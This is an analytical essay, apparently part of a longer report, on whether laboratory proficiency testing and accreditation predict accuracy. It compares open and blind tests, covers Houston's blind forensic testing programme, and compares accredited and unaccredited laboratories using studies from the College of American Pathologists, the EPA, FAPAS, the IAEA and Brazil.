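Eric Schadt, one of the study's senior authors, said in Medical Xpress (2016) that the disparities had occurred despite rigorous certification and proficiency standards. He was right, and this is a fair warning against assuming that certified laboratories are interchangeable. But the study did not test whether PT scores would have predicted the differences. Theranos might have done badly in PT for cholesterol, in which case its scores would have been consistent with its results on patient samples.

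A bias of that size should show up in PT scores. If a laboratory also reads cholesterol 9.3% low on PT samples, and its results scatter with a standard deviation of 3%, it will pass only about a third of PT events when scored against the true value. If a laboratory with such a bias has a good PT record, its PT samples might not be commutable, or its peers might share the bias.

The problem could also have started with the finger prick. PT scores would not have revealed this, because PT samples arrive in vials. Kidd and colleagues could not separate the effect of collection from the effects of sample preparation or the analyser. They also did not use a reference method for cholesterol, so they showed only that Theranos's results differed from those of two other companies, whose results agreed with each other.

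### Errors outside the measurement

Rej compared each stage in the handling of patient samples and PT samples, and judged only the analysis and the calculation of the result to be nearly identical. He would expect PT performance to match routine performance only if those two stages were the largest source of error.

How much PT reduces wrong results depends heavily on the share of errors that arise outside the analysis. If a laboratory sends out 100 wrong results a year, 30 of which arise outside the analysis, and PT leads it to halve its analytical errors, the total falls by 35. If 70 arise outside the analysis, the total falls by only 15, although the laboratory's PT scores would improve by the same amount in both cases.

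Split-specimen studies miss some of the same errors as PT. They don't detect swapped labels or delays in separating the cells from the blood, because the inspector's serum comes from the same tube as the serum first tested.

A second sample from the same patient can catch some of these faults. *The effectiveness of computer reminders for improving quality assessment for point-of-care testing*, a randomised trial in general practices, describes such a monthly check on tests that practices run themselves. The practice measures a patient's haemoglobin or glucose, and a laboratory analyses a blood sample from the same patient. The practice's result is then divided by the laboratory's, so a ratio of 1.00 is perfect agreement. If the ratio is outside the limits, the practice has to send a new pair of results, and if these also disagree too much, the laboratory helps it look for the cause. According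 to the Wadsworth Center, New York accepts a similar check for tests without suitable PT, in which a laboratory splits patients' samples with another laboratory twice a year.

This check is practical for routine use because it needs no reference method, but it is less exact. The ratio includes the laboratory's error as well as the practice's, so the limits have to be wide. For glucose, any ratio from 0.82 to 1.18 is acceptable. A practice whose results are 15% too high could pass every month, although most of its results would fail American PT.

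## Do laboratories perform better when they know they are being tested?

PT is normally an **open test**, in which samples arrive in marked packages on a date the laboratory knows in advance, so staff can take more care with them than with patients' samples. In a **blind test**, the sample is disguised as routine work, so staff have no reason to treat it differently. If laboratories make more mistakes on blind samples than on open ones, open PT scores overstate the accuracy of their routine work.

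### What special treatment does to a score

The US rules against special treatment of PT samples are hard to enforce, because an inspector who arrives months later must rely almost entirely on the laboratory's own records. Rej cites Cembrowski and Vanderlinde's 1988 survey of Pennsylvania laboratories, which suggested that some special treatment was common. He also cites Rowan, Laker and Alberti (1984) as evidence that special treatment can improve results.

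Repeat measurement alone can have a large effect. Suppose a laboratory measures each PT sample four times and reports the average, but measures each patient's sample once. If the errors are independent, averaging halves the standard deviation. For four of the cholesterol laboratories used earlier to test the scoring rule, the chance of passing a testing event changes as follows:

| Laboratory | Bias | Standard deviation of one measurement | Passes with one measurement per sample | Passes with the average of four |
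|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 5% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| D | 5% | 5% | 82% | 99.5% |
| F | 7.5% | 5% | 51% | 82% |
| G | 10% | 5% | 19% | 19% |

Laboratory D now has an excellent record, although about one in six of its patients' results is still unacceptable. Laboratory G gains nothing, because averaging does not remove bias. To improve its score, it would have to recalibrate just before the test or find out another laboratory's result. Averaging also helps less if much of the scatter comes from differences between sessions, because four measurements in one session share the same calibration error. If D's scatter were 4% between sessions and 3% within them, averaging would raise its share of acceptable results only from 84% to 88%.

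Special treatment can also make results worse. Rej had reviewed PT records and inspections for two decades, and in his experience some laboratories did worse on PT samples because the handling was unusual.

### How to disguise a test

A blind test needs material that looks real, a customer willing to submit it and a believable record to go with it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a pilot in which the agency sent blind samples to laboratories that measure lead in household dust and paint. The paint samples were hard to disguise because organisers grind proficiency testing (PT) paint to a fine powder, whereas inspectors usually collect larger chips with bits of the wall attached. EPA therefore told its helpers to describe the powder as chips from painted brick or concrete, or as dust contaminated by paint. It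 left out soil because a PT soil sample weighs one gram and a real one weighs five to ten.

The helpers were 12 clients of the laboratories, who inspected homes for lead and regularly sent samples for analysis. EPA supplied test samples in the clients' own containers, and the clients slipped them into their next batch. Many of the organisations EPA approached were small and had few samples or little money to spare, so it reimbursed the analysis fees. EPA wanted two clients for each laboratory, partly to protect the laboratory from one client's mistakes, but most laboratories had only one. EPA had also advertised for clients in a trade journal, which the laboratories could have read.

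In medicine, the customer would be a clinic, and it would have to order a test for a fictitious patient. Someone would also have to keep the result out of real patients' files.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has a routine procedure for inventing such records. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works for a drink-driving case. Quality staff take a case number from the police records system, a name and date of birth from a fake-name website, and a street address from an online map, and they invent a driving-licence number. Then they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label, and seal the tubes in an ordinary police collection kit, which goes through the police property room.

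Some kinds of evidence also need a police request for analysis. Quality staff file the request in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this, then tell the officer they have filed it, in case an analyst phones with a question about the case.

Houston spent $28,901 on supplies for blind toxicology tests in 2018, compared with $1,765 for open toxicology tests. Blind drug samples cost $165, compared with $3,060 for open drug tests, because the police let the Center use drugs due for destruction. Labour is probably the larger expense. Hundl and colleagues thought such a programme needed at least two full-time staff.

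### Blood lead: the same blood, open and blind

*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared open and blind results. Up to 42 certified clinical laboratories tested identical portions from up to 72 pools of blood. Some portions came openly from the PT organiser, and others were disguised as patients' specimens. Because the blood was the same, a lack of commutability cannot explain a difference between the open and blind results.

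The allowable error was 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever was greater. Laboratories exceeded it on 4.5% of open results and 17.7% of blind ones.

Under the four-of-five rule, a laboratory with 4.5% unacceptable results, the open error rate, would pass 98% of events, like Laboratory C. A laboratory with 17.7% would pass 78%, slightly fewer than Laboratory D. Its chance of failing at least two of three events would be about 12%, compared with 0.1% at the open error rate. Both error rates are averages, and the laboratories differed a good deal.

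In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories had significantly different open and blind results. For six of the 13, the difference might not have been enough to make their PT participation unsuccessful. The other seven scored below 80% overall on blind samples but had satisfactory records on open ones. Two of these had discrepancies so large that Parsons and colleagues thought they needed further investigation.

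Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on open samples, but that most of the differences were clinically insignificant and unlikely to affect a laboratory's PT record. That conclusion is fair for most of the laboratories, but seven of the 22 had problems that open PT did not reveal, which is a lot from a regulator's point of view.

### Lead in dust and paint

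EPA's pilot is especially relevant to accreditation, because every laboratory in it had passed an audit and taken part in open PT to gain recognition under a national accreditation programme. The blind samples came from the same batches as a recent open test. Clients submitted them in three rounds over about three months, starting within about a month of the open test.

All the laboratories had reported acceptable results in the open round. On the blind samples, 29 of about 257 results (11%) fell outside the same limits.

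This comparison is weaker than the one for blood lead. Each laboratory analysed only one open sample of each type, for a total of about 31 open results. Even if all 31 were acceptable, the 95% confidence interval for the open error rate would run from 0% to 11%, which just reaches the blind rate. The unacceptable blind results also came from only four of ten laboratories for each level of lead in dust, and three of ten for paint. The limits for acceptable results came from the open round, at three standard deviations either side of the average, so open results were bound to fit them well.

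The spread of the results gives better evidence. The table shows the standard deviations for the laboratories in the pilot, leaving out the 12 blind results that EPA classed as statistical outliers:

| Sample | Open round | Blind round 1 | Blind round 2 | Blind round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust, lower level (micrograms of lead) | 10.1 | 20.1 | 21.8 | 24.5 |
| Dust, higher level (micrograms of lead) | 19.8 | 36.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
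| Paint (% lead by weight) | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.039 |

For dust, the spread was about twice as wide on blind samples. The difference was statistically significant only when EPA analysed the logarithms of the results, as it did in the rest of its analysis. For paint, there was no significant difference. One possible reason is that the powdered paint was easy to recognise, so laboratories may have treated some of it as a test.

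EPA also wanted to see whether laboratories would improve once they began to suspect they were being tested. The results did not differ significantly between the three blind rounds, so there is no sign that the laboratories improved.

### How much of the gap is special effort?

A blind sample can go wrong in more ways than an open one because, as Rej pointed out, it also goes through the laboratory's ordinary reception and reporting. Even if staff measured both kinds with the same care, more blind results could be wrong because a clerk logged a tube under the wrong name or a sample spoiled on the way.

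Blind tests should count those errors because they also affect patients' results. But this means the 13-point gap in the blood-lead study reflects those errors as well as special effort. Open tests have a few sources of error of their own, such as dissolving freeze-dried material and filling in unfamiliar forms, which make the gap smaller than it would otherwise be.

EPA's results help distinguish between the two explanations. Six of the 93 blind paint results were outliers, and without them the spread was much the same as in the open round. EPA found that some of the outliers in the pilot were invalid amounts that laboratories had reported to their clients, which suggests reporting mistakes rather than a general lack of care. Clients also made mistakes, which EPA corrected using the laboratories' reports.

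The dust results, however, stayed widely scattered after EPA removed the outliers. A slip such as a misplaced decimal point usually produces one extreme value, whereas hurried measurement makes all the results a little worse. EPA thought that fast, high-volume, low-cost work could harm a laboratory's routine performance, and that laboratories might try to limit the harm when they knew a batch was a test. A laboratory could do this without cheating by taking more time.

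New York's blood-gas programme can also help separate the effect of preparation from the effect of knowing about a test. Laboratories received four sets of three vials by post, and an inspector brought a fifth set on an unannounced visit. Staff knew that both were tests, but only the posted samples gave them time to recalibrate the analyser or replace its electrodes first. Rej reports average scores of 91.6% on posted samples and 87.6% at inspection, a small but statistically significant difference.

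Laboratories therefore lost about 50% more points when they could not prepare. Postal and inspection scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so laboratories that did well by post tended to do well at inspection too. The four-point gap may understate the full effect of knowing about a test, because staff are presumably still careful with an inspector in the room.

### Open tests against real patients' specimens

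Some researchers have checked what laboratories reported for real patients instead of using disguised test samples. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) examined the open test results of 188 New York laboratories that identified fungi between 1982 and 1994. It compared them with the identifications that 88 of these laboratories had made of the same species in routine work on patients' specimens.

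For *Candida albicans*, a very common yeast, error rates were similar on open tests and patients' specimens. For *Candida tropicalis*, *Candida glabrata* and other common disease-causing fungi, laboratories made significantly more errors on patients' specimens. Results on open tests accurately predicted the error rate on later open tests, but for these species they did not predict the error rate on patients' specimens.

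Special effort is only part of the explanation. Organisers choose ideal examples of each fungus and grow them in the best conditions, and Reilly thought this might explain some of the difference. A fungus from a patient may look less like textbook examples, so a laboratory could make more mistakes with it even if it took the same care.

*The implementation of an external quality assurance method for point-of-care tests* reports an even sharper contrast from clinics in Tanzania that ran rapid tests for HIV and syphilis. In the three months to January 2011, every clinic scored 100% on open syphilis samples. When researchers rechecked patients' blood from dried spots, they found that one health centre had detected only 37.5% of the positive cases. That figure is based on few positive cases (95% confidence interval 19% to 59%), but even 59% would be poor. Conversely, the clinic with the lowest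 open score over seven months, 64%, did well on the rechecks.

Drug testing has a longer history of blind studies. According to Hundl and colleagues, laboratories in a 1977 national study received both open and blind samples, and made more false-positive and false-negative errors on the blind ones. Rej also cites *Crisis in drug testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985), a blind study by the Centers for Disease Control.

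### Houston's continuous programme

Most of these studies ended after a few rounds. Houston has routinely run blind tests since September 2015, alongside the open tests it needs for accreditation. By 2018 it aimed for blind cases to equal about 5% of each section's monthly casework, which came to 14 a month in toxicology and 30 in seized drugs.

Up to the end of 2018, the quality staff submitted 973 blind cases. Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily. Forty of the 901 were firearms "verifications", in which examiners knew about the exercise but could not see a colleague's conclusion. In the other 861, analysts spotted 51 tests, or 6%:

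| Section | Cases completed | Spotted as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 |

Analysts noticed signs that a case was a test, such as handwriting that was too neat for a police officer and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold one. Two analysts who worked near each other found that their drug samples had almost identical spectra. One firearms examiner correctly guessed that a case was a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

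Houston gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who spots a test, and charges $1 for a wrong guess. The rewards encourage analysts to report their suspicions, so that the quality staff can make later tests harder to recognize. They also made analysts unusually alert for tests. If analysts treat every case as a possible test, the real cases benefit, but Houston's results become a poor guide to laboratories where nobody expects a blind sample.

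The record of no unsatisfactory results is impressive but not conclusive. With no errors in 381 toxicology cases, the true error rate could be as high as 1%. With none in 25 firearms cases, it could be as high as 14%. Houston's own staff also set the standard for "satisfactory" and judged the results. When an analyst reported methamphetamine in what should have been pure cocaine, Houston's staff found that the quality team had contaminated the sample. In another case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, a mistake that an open drug test would never have exposed. Houston then added a third check for such requests.

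Firearms results depend heavily on how a satisfactory answer is defined. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 blind cases up to June 2021, in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. Of 386 pairs from the same gun, examiners correctly matched 267 and called 119 (31%) inconclusive. Of 143 pairs from different guns, they correctly ruled out 37 and called 106 (74%) inconclusive. They made no false matches or exclusions. Houston had deliberately submitted some poor-quality items, and it counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if the evidence justifies it, so an examiner can have a perfect record while rarely telling two guns apart.

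Neither Houston paper compares these results with scores from open tests on equally hard cases, so neither shows whether the Houston analysts do better when they know they are being tested.

### Why the gap is large in some fields and small in others

A gap might seem more likely in tests that depend on judgement than in automated ones, because a person who knows it is a test can look harder at a slide or a bullet. In eight of 40 verifications in Houston, two examiners who worked independently reached different conclusions and had to discuss them, which shows how much the results depend on judgement. In an ordinary check, the second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusion.

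But blood lead and dust lead are chemical measurements, and both showed a clear gap. Staff still have to calibrate and prepare the instrument and sometimes repeat a run, and they can do this more carefully for a test. Automation should narrow the gap only where it removes these chances to take extra care. A machine that processes every tube in the same way leaves less room for special treatment than a blood-gas analyser whose electrodes someone can replace the day before the test.

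The difficulty of the sample probably matters too. The gap should be widest for samples of middling difficulty, which a laboratory gets right if it is careful but often gets wrong otherwise. Laboratories get very easy samples right even without special effort, which would fit the results for *Candida albicans*. If a sample is very hard, effort may not help either. *Failure to recognize rapidly growing mycobacteria in a proficiency testing sample* describes a test in which 50 Swiss participants received a bacterium that nobody had told them to look for. Only 31 used the type of stain that would have pointed to it, and 13 identified it. They all knew it was a test, but extra care was little use to anyone who had not thought of the right organism.

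Penalties give laboratories a reason to take extra care with PT samples. A US laboratory that loses its approval for a test after repeated PT failures cannot regain it for at least six months, under the federal rules in *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*. Reilly argued that such penalties encourage staff to take extra precautions with open samples, so that PT measures a laboratory's best work instead of its typical work. This is plausible, but none of these comparisons contrasted heavy penalties with light ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. Parsons and colleagues suggested an occasional blind test as a deterrent. If a laboratory could lose its approval over any sample, it would have less reason to reserve its best work for the samples it knows are tests.

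## Do accredited laboratories make fewer errors than unaccredited ones?

The College of American Pathologists runs both a PT programme and an accreditation programme. Many laboratories take its PT samples without seeking its accreditation, so the College can compare the two groups on the same samples. Lawson and colleagues report three such comparisons between 1986 and 1994, and accredited laboratories did better overall in each.

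The 1986 comparison counted the laboratories that had at least one unacceptable result for a substance during the year:

| Substance | Accredited by the College | Not accredited by the College |
|---|---|---|
| AST (a liver enzyme) | 27.1% of 2,233 | 30.0% of 2,838 |
| Phosphorus | 8.4% of 2,546 | 15.2% of 2,009 |
| Glucose | 5.8% of 3,043 | 10.7% of 4,675 |
| Potassium | 3.1% of 3,016 | 5.6% of 4,443 |

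Each group included thousands of laboratories, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gaps for glucose, phosphorus and potassium. The gap for AST is proportionally much smaller, and more than a quarter of accredited laboratories still had an unacceptable result. Accreditation status is also a poor guide to any one laboratory's performance, since nearly nine in ten unaccredited laboratories had no unacceptable glucose result all year.

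For 1991 to 1994, the College calculated the share of all graded results that were unacceptable:

| Specialty | 1991: accredited | 1991: others | 1994: accredited | 1994: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1.36% | 2.62% | 0.74% | 1.71% |
| Bacteriology | 4.37% | 7.60% | 2.94% | 4.52% |
| Immunology, numerical results | 2.01% | 3.10% | 1.50% | 2.83% |
| Immunology, categorical results | 0.96% | 1.32% | 0.74% | 1.01% |

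Both groups had lower rates in 1994 than in 1991, but unaccredited laboratories still had a higher rate in chemistry in 1994 than accredited ones had in 1991.

These failure rates make the difference in accuracy look larger than it is. In 1994, the average chemistry result from an accredited laboratory missed the assigned value by 29.2% of the allowable error, compared with 34.8% for the others. For cholesterol, which has an allowable error of 10%, that is an average miss of 2.9% rather than 3.5%. Unacceptable results lie at the far ends of the distribution, so a small reduction in scatter removes a large share of them. If errors followed a normal curve, these averages would mean failure rates of about 0.6% and 2.2%, an even wider gap than the College found.

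By 1994 the federal rules also covered nearly all of the "others", so the comparison is between the College's programme and other forms of oversight, not between oversight and none. The College also had a stake in the result because it runs the accreditation programme, and it supplied the data. It could not easily distort a count of unacceptable results, but it could choose which comparisons to publish.

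### Hospital size accounts for about half the gap

The College's comparison for 1988 to 1990 is the most useful for judging cause, because it separates laboratories by type. It gave each laboratory an index for its PT results over the three years, with penalties for large bias and poor precision, so a lower index is better. These are the figures for a set of five common chemistry tests, including glucose and cholesterol:

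| Type of laboratory | Accredited: index (number) | Others: index (number) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 1–99 beds | 70.6 (288) | 73.1 (932) | 2.5 |
| Hospital, 100–500 beds | 55.9 (1,486) | 61.3 (787) | 5.4 |
| Hospital, more than 500 beds | 56.5 (300) | 61.2 (83) | 4.7 |
| Independent | 55.3 (146) | 69.6 (243) | 14.3 |
| Other | 61.1 (52) | 68.0 (251) | 6.9 |
| All laboratories | 58.1 (2,402) | 68.2 (2,552) | 10.1 |

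Small hospitals did badly whether or not they had accreditation. They made up 41% of the unaccredited laboratories in the five categories but only 13% of the accredited ones, so some of the overall gap of 10.1 must come from differences in hospital size.

If each category's gap is weighted by the number of laboratories in it, the average gap is 5.4, just over half of the original. The same calculation for a second set of five tests, including sodium and creatinine, reduces the gap from 8.9 to 4.3. The type and size of the laboratory therefore account for roughly half of the apparent advantage of accredited laboratories.

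In the smallest hospitals, the gap was not statistically significant on any of the College's four versions of the index, even with a lenient 10% significance threshold and a large sample of 1,220 hospitals. If inspection improved accuracy in much the same way everywhere, small hospitals should have benefited too. Perhaps their main problems were ones that inspectors could not fix, such as too few staff or too few samples for staff to stay in practice.

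Independent laboratories had the widest gap, but the College did not divide them by size. They can range from a single room to a national company, so size may also explain part of the 14.3.

### Why other comparisons found no gap

Researchers outside American medicine have mostly found little or no advantage for accredited laboratories. In *Considerations on the efficacy of accreditation and laboratory performance*, a review from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Steel and Turner listed seven papers and judged that six found a small positive effect or none and one found a strong effect. Their list omits the College's comparisons, and one of the six papers is about compliance with the federal rules rather than accreditation, so the tally is a poor summary of the evidence and the individual studies are more informative.

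King and colleagues (1999) looked at four proficiency testing schemes in different fields, including clinical chemistry, and found no evidence that accredited or certified laboratories did better than the rest. In the same year, Örnemark and colleagues reported no difference between accredited and unaccredited laboratories that measured zinc in human serum. That test compared results with a reference value, so it could detect a bias that the laboratories shared. A later round of the same European programme, on traces of cadmium in water, had a similar outcome.

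The exception is Morris and Macey (2004), who compared average proficiency testing scores and the number of unsatisfactory scores for five kinds of measurement in 1997 and 2001. Steel and Turner classed the paper as strongly supporting accreditation.

A study of food laboratories suggests how both sets of findings could be right. *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test* (Mathieson, Wood and colleagues, 2008) used data from FAPAS, a PT scheme for food analysis that asks participants whether their method was accredited. It covered 50 randomly chosen combinations of substance and test material from the 2006 reports. With outliers excluded, results from accredited and unaccredited methods differed in average and spread by no more than chance would produce. But outliers were about twice as common among results from unaccredited methods.

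The outliers matter most because they are the results most likely to mislead whoever ordered the test. Suppose 4% of unaccredited results and 2% of accredited ones are outliers. A researcher who excludes them and compares the rest will conclude that accreditation makes no difference, although unaccredited laboratories make twice as many serious errors. That ratio is close to the College's for chemistry, where unaccredited laboratories had 1.9 times as many unacceptable results as accredited ones in 1991 and 2.3 times as many in 1994.

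### Radioactive materials: the same pattern in a smaller study

Karfopoulos, Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the joint IAEA/EEAE Intercomparison exercise on radioanalytical characterization of NORM*, concluded that accreditation status did not correlate with accuracy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Greece's atomic energy commission sent 35 laboratories samples of phosphate ore and phosphogypsum, a by-product of fertiliser manufacture. Both materials contain natural radioactive elements, which the laboratories measured by their usual methods. Results came back from 31 laboratories in 21 countries, of which 19 were accredited and 12 were not.

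| | Accredited | Unaccredited |
|---|---|---|
| **Phosphate ore** | | |
| Results acceptably close to the assigned value | 87% | 84% |
| Results unacceptably far from it | 6% | 14% |
| Acceptable "precision" | 54% | 71% |
| **Phosphogypsum** | | |
| Results acceptably close to the assigned value | 79% | 76% |
| Results unacceptably far from it | 10% | 22% |
| Acceptable "precision" | 55% | 64% |

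Accredited and unaccredited laboratories had almost equal shares of acceptable results, but unaccredited laboratories had more than twice the share of unacceptable ones, as in the food scheme. The remaining results fell into a "warning" band. This is only weak evidence of a difference, because one bad laboratory can contribute several bad results. For example, one participant reported about 20 times too much uranium-238 in the ore, probably because it used the wrong units, and its results for two other radioactive elements were far too high in both samples.

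Karfopoulos and colleagues assessed "precision" by whether the margin of error that a laboratory stated for its result was realistic, not by how closely its repeated measurements agreed. Accredited laboratories did worse on this measure, which is a real weakness if a customer relies on the stated margin to decide whether a material is safe.

Karfopoulos and colleagues also report that three of 19 accredited laboratories (16%) were accurate on everything they measured, compared with six of 12 unaccredited ones (50%). A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if accreditation made no difference. Each laboratory could also choose which elements to report, so the comparison favours those that reported fewer. If every result has a 90% chance of being accurate, a laboratory that reports four results has a 66% chance of getting them all right, but one that reports 20 has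 a 12% chance.

They suggested that accredited laboratories might have become complacent, or that the unaccredited ones might have been more careful or experienced, but acknowledged that they could not tell from their questionnaire.

### Too few laboratories, or too few mistakes

Many of the studies that found no difference were too small to have much chance of detecting one. A study would need about 490 laboratories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the College's for glucose in 1986 (5.8% against 10.7%).

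For *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests* (2021), Tangni, Huybrechts and colleagues sent laboratories cornflakes in 2019 and rusks in 2020, both contaminated with mycotoxins (poisons made by moulds). Accredited methods supplied 19 of the 25 sets of results in the first round and 20 of the 26 in the second, leaving six from unaccredited methods each time. They saw no clear difference between accredited and unaccredited laboratories. But if two of 20 accredited laboratories had performed poorly, four of the six unaccredited ones would have had to do so for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

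A scheme in Shanghai had the further problem that almost every laboratory got everything right. *External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing for HLA-B*58:01 Allele in Shanghai* (Quan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a gene variant that greatly increases the risk of a life-threatening skin reaction to the gout drug allopurinol. Twice a year in 2023 and 2024, laboratories received five samples of cultured cells and had to say whether each carried the variant.

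| Round | Accredited | Unaccredited | Laboratories with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 6 | 11 | 14 of 17 |
| 2023, second | 6 | 10 | 16 of 16 |
| 2024, first | 19 | 15 | 33 of 34 |
| 2024, second | 19 | 14 | 33 of 33 |

In the first round, five of six accredited laboratories (83.3%) and nine of 11 unaccredited ones (81.8%) had full marks. These groups are so small that if one more accredited laboratory had made a mistake, the accredited figure would have fallen to 66.7%. The second and fourth rounds could not show a difference because no laboratory made a mistake.

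Quan and colleagues thought experience with the scheme mattered more than accreditation. All 13 laboratories that had taken part before 2023 got full marks in the first round, compared with one of four newcomers. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but one that large did not recur. At least 14 of the 15 laboratories that joined in the third round got full marks at their first attempt.

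### Brazil: better PT scores, equal numbers of incorrect reports

All of these comparisons depend on samples that laboratories know to be tests. A Brazilian programme also collects a measure closer to the patient. Berlitz, Lopes and colleagues, in *Impact of Laboratory Accreditation on the Performance of Quality Indicators*, compared six indicators that laboratories submitted monthly from January 2022 to July 2023. They expressed five of them on the "sigma" scale, on which a higher number means fewer failures:

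| Indicator (median of each group) | Accredited by SBPC/ML | Accredited by others | Unaccredited |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT performance | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Incorrect reports | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Having to collect a sample again | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Late results for outpatients | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Failure to communicate critical results | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Patient satisfaction | 91% | 88% | 74% |

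SBPC/ML is the Brazilian Society of Clinical Pathology and Laboratory Medicine. Berlitz and colleagues gave one figure for incorrect reports and repeat collections, and described all three groups as similar on these measures.

The difference in PT scores is larger than it looks. On the usual conversion, a score of 3.7 corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.4%, and a score of 3.4 to about 2.9%, again about double. But incorrect reports, the indicator most relevant to patients, were equally rare in all three groups, at about one in 9,000.

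The equal reported rates are weaker evidence against accreditation than they seem, because laboratories supply the figures themselves and can report only the mistakes they notice. If an accredited laboratory makes half as many mistakes as an unaccredited one but notices twice the share of them, the two will report the same rate. Still, the figures are not evidence that patients of accredited laboratories received fewer wrong reports.

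Accredited laboratories most clearly outperformed unaccredited ones in punctuality and patient satisfaction. This fits the view of Cortez and colleagues (2003), quoted by Steel and Turner, that accreditation gives assurance about organisation (records, contracts and deadlines). Laboratories accredited by another body did worse than unaccredited ones at communicating critical results.

Two of the study's authors are affiliated with SBPC/ML, whose laboratories performed best. According to Lab Manager's *Laboratory Accreditation Benefits*, the Canadian Association for Laboratory Accreditation also reports that accredited laboratories consistently outperform others in PT. It too sells both accreditation and PT. Favourable findings so far come disproportionately from organisations with a stake in accreditation. But these organisations also hold the most data, and the College's studies are large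 enough to detect a gap that most independent studies would miss.

### What inspectors find, and whether they agree

If inspections make results more accurate, inspectors should find faults that affect results, and two inspectors visiting the same laboratory should find mostly the same faults.

Wilson, Smye and Wallace (2015), in *Meta‐audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections*, examined 14 years of records from a public health laboratory in Belfast. The laboratory held accreditation under ISO 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. Its own staff carried out frequent internal audits to check that it complied. Two clinical scientists from outside the laboratory reviewed the records and judged whether each breach could have led to an invalid result or poor service:

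| Outcome of internal audit, 2000–2013 | Number of audits |
|---|---|
| No breach of the standard | 143 |
| Breach with no likely effect on results or service | 170 |
| Breach that could possibly have had an effect | 17 |
| Breach likely to have had an effect | 1 |
| Audit begun because of a problem already known | 2 |
| Total | 333 |

About nine in ten of the 188 breaches had no likely effect. Many involved small changes to the wording of written procedures or the control of document versions. The auditors recorded equipment without an identification label almost twice as often as defective equipment.

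The one breach in the "likely" row involved a computerised counter that miscounted bacterial colonies in certain circumstances. Internal and external auditors had both considered the counter without finding the fault. The laboratory discovered it through PT, after results for five samples fell outside the limits over ten months.

Wilson and colleagues also reviewed four annual visits by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national accreditor, which produced 58 findings. The proportions of trivial and serious findings were broadly similar to those from the internal audits, but internal auditors tended to raise clerical matters, while the external assessors tended to raise harms they thought might occur.

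This is weak evidence on whether inspectors agree, because two sets of auditors can find the same proportion of trivial faults without finding any of the same faults. The two scientists in Belfast recorded a joint opinion on each breach, so their results don't measure agreement either. To measure it, two teams would have to inspect the same laboratory independently at about the same time and then compare their lists. The repeat inspections that CMS arranges for some accredited American laboratories are closer to this design.

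Wilson and colleagues concluded that accreditation is like a poor screening test, with many false alarms and few real discoveries. They openly criticise accreditation, calling it "homeopathy for laboratories", and two of the three had quality-management duties. Their data come from one laboratory and could also be interpreted more favourably. Most of the breaches that could have affected results occurred in the first two years, when staff had little experience of accreditation. Preparing for inspection may have led the laboratory to fix its serious faults early, so later auditors found mostly minor ones, such as problems with labels and version numbers. Without a similar unaccredited laboratory for comparison, the records cannot show whether inspection had no effect or had already prompted the most important corrections.

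Steel and Turner give reasons why assessors might be too lenient. Assessors and laboratory staff belong to a small community and often know each other. Laboratories pay for accreditation and, where several accreditors compete, can move to a less demanding one. Losing accreditation can put a laboratory out of business, which makes assessors reluctant to withdraw it. These pressures could weaken the link between accreditation and accuracy, but Steel and Turner did not measure their effects.

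### Would the same laboratories have done better anyway?

About half of the gap the College found remains after adjustment for laboratory type and size. The College did not adjust these comparisons for test volume, staff training or instrument quality. Peer-group scoring does not remove the extra scatter in results from an old or badly maintained analyser.

Money is an obvious link between accreditation and all three, since Wilson and colleagues estimated that accreditation raised their laboratory's costs by about a third. Lawson and colleagues acknowledged that their studies were not designed to find the cause of the gap, but they listed possible causes. These include the laboratory's director and its general attention to quality, both of which could have been in place before any inspection.

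How strong would such a hidden difference have to be to explain everything? Suppose accreditation has no effect, and that laboratories are either well run or badly run. To produce the College's 1994 chemistry rates of 0.74% and 1.71%, the two kinds would have to be divided like this:

| Unacceptable results: well run | Unacceptable results: badly run | Accredited laboratories that are well run | Others that are well run |
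|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.0% | 90% | 52% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 84% | 19% |
| 0.6% | 1.8% | 88% | 8% |

The first row is believable, since hospital size was nearly as unevenly distributed: 87% of accredited laboratories and 59% of the others were not in small hospitals. But it requires badly run laboratories to make six times as many errors as well-run ones. The last row, where the difference is only threefold, is hard to believe because it requires almost no unaccredited laboratory to be well run. Selection could therefore explain the whole gap only if it were strong, but it could more easily explain part of it.

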